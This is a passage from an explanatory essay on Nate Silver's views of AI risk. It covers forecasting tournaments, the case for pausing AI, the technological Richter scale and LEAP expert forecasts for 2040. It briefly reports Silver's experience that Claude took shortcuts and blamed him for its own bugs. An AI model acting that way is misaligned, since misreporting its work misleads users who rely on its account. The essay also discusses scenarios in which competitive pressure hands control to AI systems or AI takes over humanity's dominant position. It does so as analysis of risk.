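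The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of an AI-caused disaster within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Disasters here included extinction or the loss of half the population. Most of these sceptics therefore seem to think the danger is real but distant.

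The tournament's short-term questions offer a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved, four of which concerned AI's performance on tests. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

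Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This supports Silver's choice on the speed of progress, which was one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates. It doesn't show that the experts are right about what powerful AI will do. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about green technology. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks.

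### Whether to stop

When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, both the experts and the more sceptical superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Silver opposes stopping AI altogether. He would not press a button that permanently ended AI development, and told 80,000 Hours that it is "key" to his answer that he would get another chance to press it in ten years. Waiting would let him learn more before making an irreversible choice.

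But waiting keeps the choice open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. In September 2024 Silver thought a sudden leap in AI's abilities had become less likely. He expected plateaus as developers ran out of text to train on, and thought the step from near-human to superhuman ability might take much longer. Progress didn't plateau, and faster progress makes a ten-year wait more dangerous. It also means that stopping would give up more, since whatever good AI can do would arrive sooner too.

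Silver's other argument is that a halt of several decades would be unfair, though he thinks short pauses may be reasonable. He considers a long halt selfish of people in rich countries, who already live well. If every country had Norway's standard of living, he might agree that it was time to focus on preserving what people had, for instance through nuclear disarmament and defences against asteroids. Since most countries are nowhere near that, he asks what right wealthy Westerners have to "close the gate". He also worries that economic growth has slowed and that falling birth rates will leave too few workers to support the old. Wiblin likes the fairness argument because it reverses the usual accusation that people in Silicon Valley build AI for their own benefit. He says people in poverty have the most to gain if the benefits spread.

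We can test this with the River's own method. Wiblin imagines a delay that lowers the risk of doom from 20% to 15%. Suppose that the delay lasts ten years and that doom means everyone dies. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 400 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, so AI would have to prevent two-thirds of all deaths during that decade to make the delay a mistake. At the other end of Silver's range, the same proportional reduction would lower the risk from 2% to 1.5% and save 40 million lives on average. AI would then need to prevent only about 7% of deaths, which is much easier to imagine.

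This leaves out the interests of future generations, which favour delay, and the relief of poverty, which favours speed. It still shows that Silver's range of 2–20% is too wide to settle whether a ten-year halt would be selfish. Poor people have more to gain from AI, but they would die in an extinction just as rich people would.

Wiblin's main reply is that most of the world has no say. American voters have some influence over how much risk AI companies take, with Californians perhaps having a little more, as do a few Chinese officials and possibly some British voters. Nigerians who want a different balance of risk and reward can do almost nothing. Silver responds with a proposal from the technology executive Emmett Shear, which he left out of the book, to select citizens at random, as for a jury, and have them deliberate. Silver's own argument assumes that people in poor countries would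 want AI development to continue, and a panel that included them would be a good test of that assumption.

After reporting from Wisconsin and Michigan, the journalist Jasmine Sun made a similar objection in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a conversation with Silver (2026). She hears people in Silicon Valley argue that a 50% chance of everyone living forever outweighs a 20% chance of everyone dying, and say they would "roll the dice a few times". Three rolls at those odds leave a 51% chance of survival. Sun doubts that most people would take the bet, and objects to Silicon Valley taking it on their behalf.

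Consent is a problem for both sides, since a permanent halt would also impose one group's choice on everyone else. But a mistaken pause is a lesser imposition than extinction, because a government can end it and extinction is permanent. This favours the short pauses that Silver already allows, and counts equally against his button and reckless building.

### Casino capitalism and three principles

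Silver also worries about futures in which nobody dies, including one he calls "hyper-commodified casino capitalism". Companies would use personal data and AI to work out the most each customer would pay for something, such as a flight from New York to London, and charge exactly that. They would also steer people's choices in subtly coercive ways. People with good intuitions about what the algorithms are doing could profit, while everyone else would be taken advantage of. Silver considers this catastrophic but not existential. It resembles the third meaning of doom, in which people survive with less control over their lives, and it could happen without misaligned AI, since the systems would be doing what their owners want.

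In the book's last chapter, Silver proposes agency, plurality and reciprocity as principles for the age of AI, modelled on the French motto of liberty, equality and fraternity. Agency means having good options whose drawbacks are clear, rather than merely many options, so casino capitalism directly violates it. Plurality means that no person, group or ideology gains too much power. Reciprocity, which comes from game theory, means treating others as intelligent players who will respond to what you do.

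McCluskey feels "kind of good" about the motto but says it doesn't express his own goals clearly enough to adopt. It is also hard to apply to the question of whether to stop, because plurality counts against both letting a few companies decide for everyone and having a world authority strong enough to enforce a halt.

### Silver's views since the book

Since 2024 Silver has paid more attention to how politics and AI will affect each other. His April 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* was about AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He had commented on an early draft of the scenario. By the summer of 2026 he said AI was taking up more and more of his thinking, and he had spent about 700 hours since March building election and sports models with Claude and ChatGPT. He found that Claude took shortcuts and blamed him for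 its own bugs, which he suspected was a way of saving computing power.

Silver's main objection to AI 2027 is that it plays down politics, although he credits it with predicting that the leading AI company would become very unpopular. He doesn't believe that AI could replace human labour quickly while politics carried on as normal. About 70% of Americans already oppose data centers in their communities, and Silver thinks AI companies were bound to struggle with a pitch that combines mass job losses with a 10% chance of destroying the world. Sun's contacts in the industry regard local bans as a minor obstacle, because companies are already building enough data centers for the next few years and can build more in Canada or Australia.

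Silver thinks AI may bring political upheaval on the scale of the American and French revolutions, which accompanied the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks the forecasts of rapid change may be wrong because they describe a politically impossible world, and he says he doesn't know which view is right. Upheaval could make a catastrophe more likely, because a government fighting for its survival would be badly placed to supervise a dangerous technology. If the forecasts are wrong, people would have more time to make AI safe.

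## The technological Richter scale and its use in forecasting AI

Silver's doubt about the forecasts of rapid change is partly about how big a change AI will bring. To describe the size of such changes, he introduces the technological Richter scale (TRS) about 80% of the way through the book. The scale ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Mowshowitz thought the idea useful enough to discuss separately from his review, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), where he quotes Silver's definition of every level.

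| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | One that comes in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone uses but never spreads | A family's slightly better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention somebody pays for | A commercial sale, or a sale of the rights |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
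| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, which disrupts its field and has some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the microwave oven, the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7), the blockchain |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, which disrupts society broadly | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
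| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever, which permanently changes human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch, which alters the fate of the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another "technological singularity" |

On Silver's scale, as with earthquakes, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it and a tenth as frequent. A 7 should therefore occur about once a decade, an 8 once a century and a 9 once a millennium. Extending the pattern gives a 10 every ten thousand years or so, which roughly fits the only earlier event Silver puts in this class, humanity's rise to dominance over the last twelve thousand years.

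Taken literally, the two properties also mean that ten thousand years should contain ten 9s, which together have the same effect as one 10. An AI that reached level 10 by 2040 would bring about as much change as those ten 9s in a few decades.

Silver's examples arrived more often than his timetable implies. Electricity, automobiles and the internet all arrived within little more than a century, and only about 500 years separate the printing press from nuclear weapons. His wording allows for some of this, since several inventions can be candidates for technology of the century. But if big inventions have become more common, a count based on past millennia will understate the chance that AI is one of them.

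### Placing an invention

Every placement on Silver's scale is a judgement, because social impact has no unit. On the original Richter scale, one more unit means ten times as much ground motion and about 32 times as much energy, and anyone with the right equipment can check the measurement.

Mowshowitz disputes several of Silver's ratings. He doesn't rank the blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, as high as credit cards, or even above the microwave oven. He cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrency together had a market value of about $2 trillion. When he polled his Twitter followers, blockchain lost heavily to various technologies rated 6, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He thinks Silver underrates credit cards because smooth payments matter so much. He accepts a 7 for them but finds an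 8 plausible.

Silver is probably right about blockchain, but his evidence shows how hard the scale is to apply. The dollar figures compare time saved with the price of an asset, and even at face value one is only 2.25 times the other, or about a third of a level. His followers ranked electricity above the internet in polls, but a ranking can't show that electricity is ten times as important. So the order of the inventions has some support, but the tenfold steps are an assumption. If credit cards could be a low 7 or an 8, informed people can disagree about a familiar technology by a factor of nearly ten.

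Silver's ratings also mix actual and potential effects. Fire and the wheel are 9s because of what they did. Silver concedes that nuclear weapons' effect on daily life isn't obvious, but he rates them a 9 because, in expected-value terms, they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. If potential counts, anyone who accepts Silver's 2–20% chance of an AI catastrophe could call AI a 9 regardless of what it has done so far.

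### Good and bad outcomes

A technology can rank high on the scale whether its effects are good or bad, so Silver includes a chart of how AI might turn out at each of the upper levels, from extraordinarily positive to very bad. At level 10 he expects one extreme or the other, and the chart gives them even odds.

Mowshowitz thinks Silver's chart is too pessimistic about level 8. He sees an AI that stops there as a powerful tool in a world still run by people, and he gives at least a 70% chance that the result would be extraordinarily good. His one worry is that such an AI might enable some highly disruptive technology that nobody can defend against. He can hardly imagine AI stopping at level 9, because whatever got it there would soon take it to 10, but he guesses that Silver's odds for that level are reasonable.

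At level 10, Mowshowitz thinks the odds are against humanity, even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their owners want. If everyone has such a system, a company that lets its AI make more of the decisions will beat one that waits for human approval, and the same goes for countries. Each gains by handing over more, so control passes to the AIs although nobody chose that result. People could no longer earn a living in competition with the machines and would need protections that everyone agrees to enforce, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve. For people to survive a 10, he thinks several things would usually have to go better than he expects, and much of his remaining hope is that he has misunderstood the problem.

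One commenter on the post denies that there is a strong default in either direction. The same starting point, capable AI that does what people want, could give everyone almost unlimited cheap labour and lead to abundance. AI might also help governments and companies manage the competition, for instance by making agreements easier to reach. Systems trained to satisfy their overseers might also continue to place some value on doing so. These possibilities weaken Mowshowitz's confidence more than his argument, because rivals would still have to take these ways out of the race while each has a reason to defect. Nobody has data on level 10 events, so Silver's even odds mostly reflect ignorance about which side is right.

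### Disputes about the level

Mowshowitz's most useful claim is that people who argue about AI risk are often arguing, without noticing, about how high AI will get on the scale. He says most of the sensible arguments that things will be fine are that AI won't become a 10, and few are that humanity would do well if it did. Someone who expects an 8 but agrees that a 9 or more would be alarming disagrees with him about how far the technology will go, but hardly about how dangerous it would be. He lists more than thirty arguments against transformational AI and takes only a few seriously. The best is that AI may be near the top of an S-curve, where progress slows after a steep rise because data runs short or costs grow too fast.

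McCluskey describes the same split between sceptics, who say AI will be at most an 8 this century, and worriers, who say it will be more like a 10. He says "approximately nobody" expects it to land between 8.5 and 9.5 in the next few decades. He expects it to pass 9.5 in a decade or so, partly because he has watched AI change from very specialised to quite general. He admits he can't turn this impression into numbers that would persuade a sceptic.

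The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament only partly supports the claim. Some of the superforecasters' optimism came from expecting slower progress, but they were still much less worried than the experts when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. The two groups therefore also disagreed about what a very powerful AI would do.

A forecast on this scale also needs a date. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay by a blogger who usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, predicts "Richter 10.0 AI" within 50 years, meaning AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that are almost as capable, and major advances in materials and manufacturing. The essay argues that regulation and other bottlenecks would slow the change for a while, but that sufficiently independent AI would eventually find ways around them, such as building an industry in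 the asteroid belt. The blogger could consistently forecast an 8 for 2040 and a 10 for 2075. Someone who compared only the 8 with McCluskey's 9.5 would mistake a disagreement about timing for one about what AI can ever become.

### Forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute has turned the scale into a survey question tied to a specific date, as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

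In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts and the public for the probability that AI's net impact on society would match each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. On average, experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or higher and a 32% chance of level 9 or higher, while the public gave 43% and 22%. One expert wrote that a technology of the decade was "assured" and that AI might do for intelligence what the printing press did for information.

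LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares the mean forecasts of people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
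| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

On a scale with tenfold steps, the experts' rise of 0.20 corresponds to about 1.6 times the impact, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 to about 2.5 times. Individual forecasts were fairly stable. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

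In the 2026 wave as a whole, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave the same levels 34%, 23% and 8.5%. LEAP's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

The 24% given to level 9 is hard to reconcile with McCluskey's remark. If everyone expected either an 8 or a 10, level 9 should have received less probability than level 10, but it received more than twice as much. He could still be right that few people think 9 is the most likely level, because the average can reach 24% if many people consider it a serious possibility. He was also describing a debate between committed sceptics and worriers, while LEAP recruited far more widely.

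Many of LEAP's experts also seem to think AI could reach level 9 without matching human professionals, which Mowshowitz finds almost inconceivable. LEAP defined AGI as affordable AI that beats at least nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% chance that experts gave to level 9 or 10 by 2040.

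Nobody will ever score these forecasts. LEAP calls the question "inherently subjective" in its instructions and offers $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations, so panellists had no financial reason to get the numbers right. LEAP could have planned to ask a panel in 2040 to place AI on the scale, just as it plans to ask its panel in December 2030 which scenario came true for a question about the speed of AI progress.

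### What the average hides

A mean of 8.06 suggests that experts expect something like electricity. But it is an average of levels, and each level is supposed to be ten times the last. As an illustration, count the impact of a level 8 technology as 1, so that a 9 counts as 10 and a 10 counts as 100, and apply the experts' 2026 probabilities:

| Level | Probability | Impact | Probability × impact | Share of total |
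|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.40 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11.00 | 80% |

The total is 13.75. Level 10 accounts for 80% of it, although experts thought level 10 less than a third as likely as level 8. Levels 7 and below would add almost nothing. An impact of 13.75 corresponds to about 9.1 on the scale, a whole level above the mean forecast. In Bankman-Fried's coin flips, a few extremely valuable worlds likewise produced nearly all of the average.

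The result depends heavily on the tenfold steps, which nobody has measured. Level 10 would supply about 48% of the total if each level were only three times the last, and about 93% with the 32-fold steps of earthquake energy. The calculation also measures only the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad. At Silver's even odds, an 11% chance of level 10 means a 5.5% chance of a very bad outcome and an equal chance of a very good one. That 5.5% is within his own 2–20% range, even though a mean forecast of 8.06 sounds fairly relaxed.

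### Where AI stands

In January 2025 Silver wrote in Silver Bulletin that AI would rate at least a high 7 or a low 8, which would make it about as important as social media and perhaps nearly as important as the internet. Mowshowitz had gone further a few months earlier. He thought an 8.0 was already certain, though he conceded that AI had not yet affected the world as much as the 7s had. He reasoned that even if the models stopped improving, they would become cheaper, developers would build better tools around them, and people would work them into their lives. He also argued that any substantial advance beyond a GPT-5 level of ability would take AI into the 9s and probably to 10. Developers have since made that advance, so by his argument AI should now reach at least a 9.

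The effects LEAP measured were still modest. Murphy and colleagues report that generative AI assisted about 4% of American work hours in November 2024, and that about 6% of adults used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Those numbers fit the definition of a 7 on the scale. They are well out of date, but even if AI assisted 18% of work hours by 2030, as the median expert expected, most work would still be done without it.

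AI's abilities have grown faster than the panel expected. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on the same measure.

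A bigger surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Experts gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

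LEAP's question may stay open after the problem has been solved. For a yes, the Clay Institute must report a solution, and at least three of five mathematicians on a panel must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably not achievable without AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If it reports nothing until then, the official answer for 2027 could still be no.

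The proof counts against some of the reasons given for the low forecasts, though one surprise can't prove that 10% or 20% was a bad forecast. Several panellists wrote that current AI systems could not produce the deep new ideas such a problem needs, or that success would require entirely new architectures. A panellist who expected AI to reach only level 7 for those reasons should now raise that forecast. LEAP last asked about the scale six months before the proof, so its 11% for level 10 may already be too low.

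The levels describe what happens to society, so the proof did not itself move AI up a level. Even within mathematics, some of the hypothesis's consequences were already familiar, because mathematicians had for decades derived results by assuming it was true. Whether the ability behind the proof changes most people's lives depends on what else it can do, and on how quickly companies, regulators and the public put it to use. This can be slow in medicine, where new drugs that succeeded in the 2010s took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trials to approval. At that pace, an AI-designed drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients in the middle of 2037, three and a half years before LEAP's deadline.
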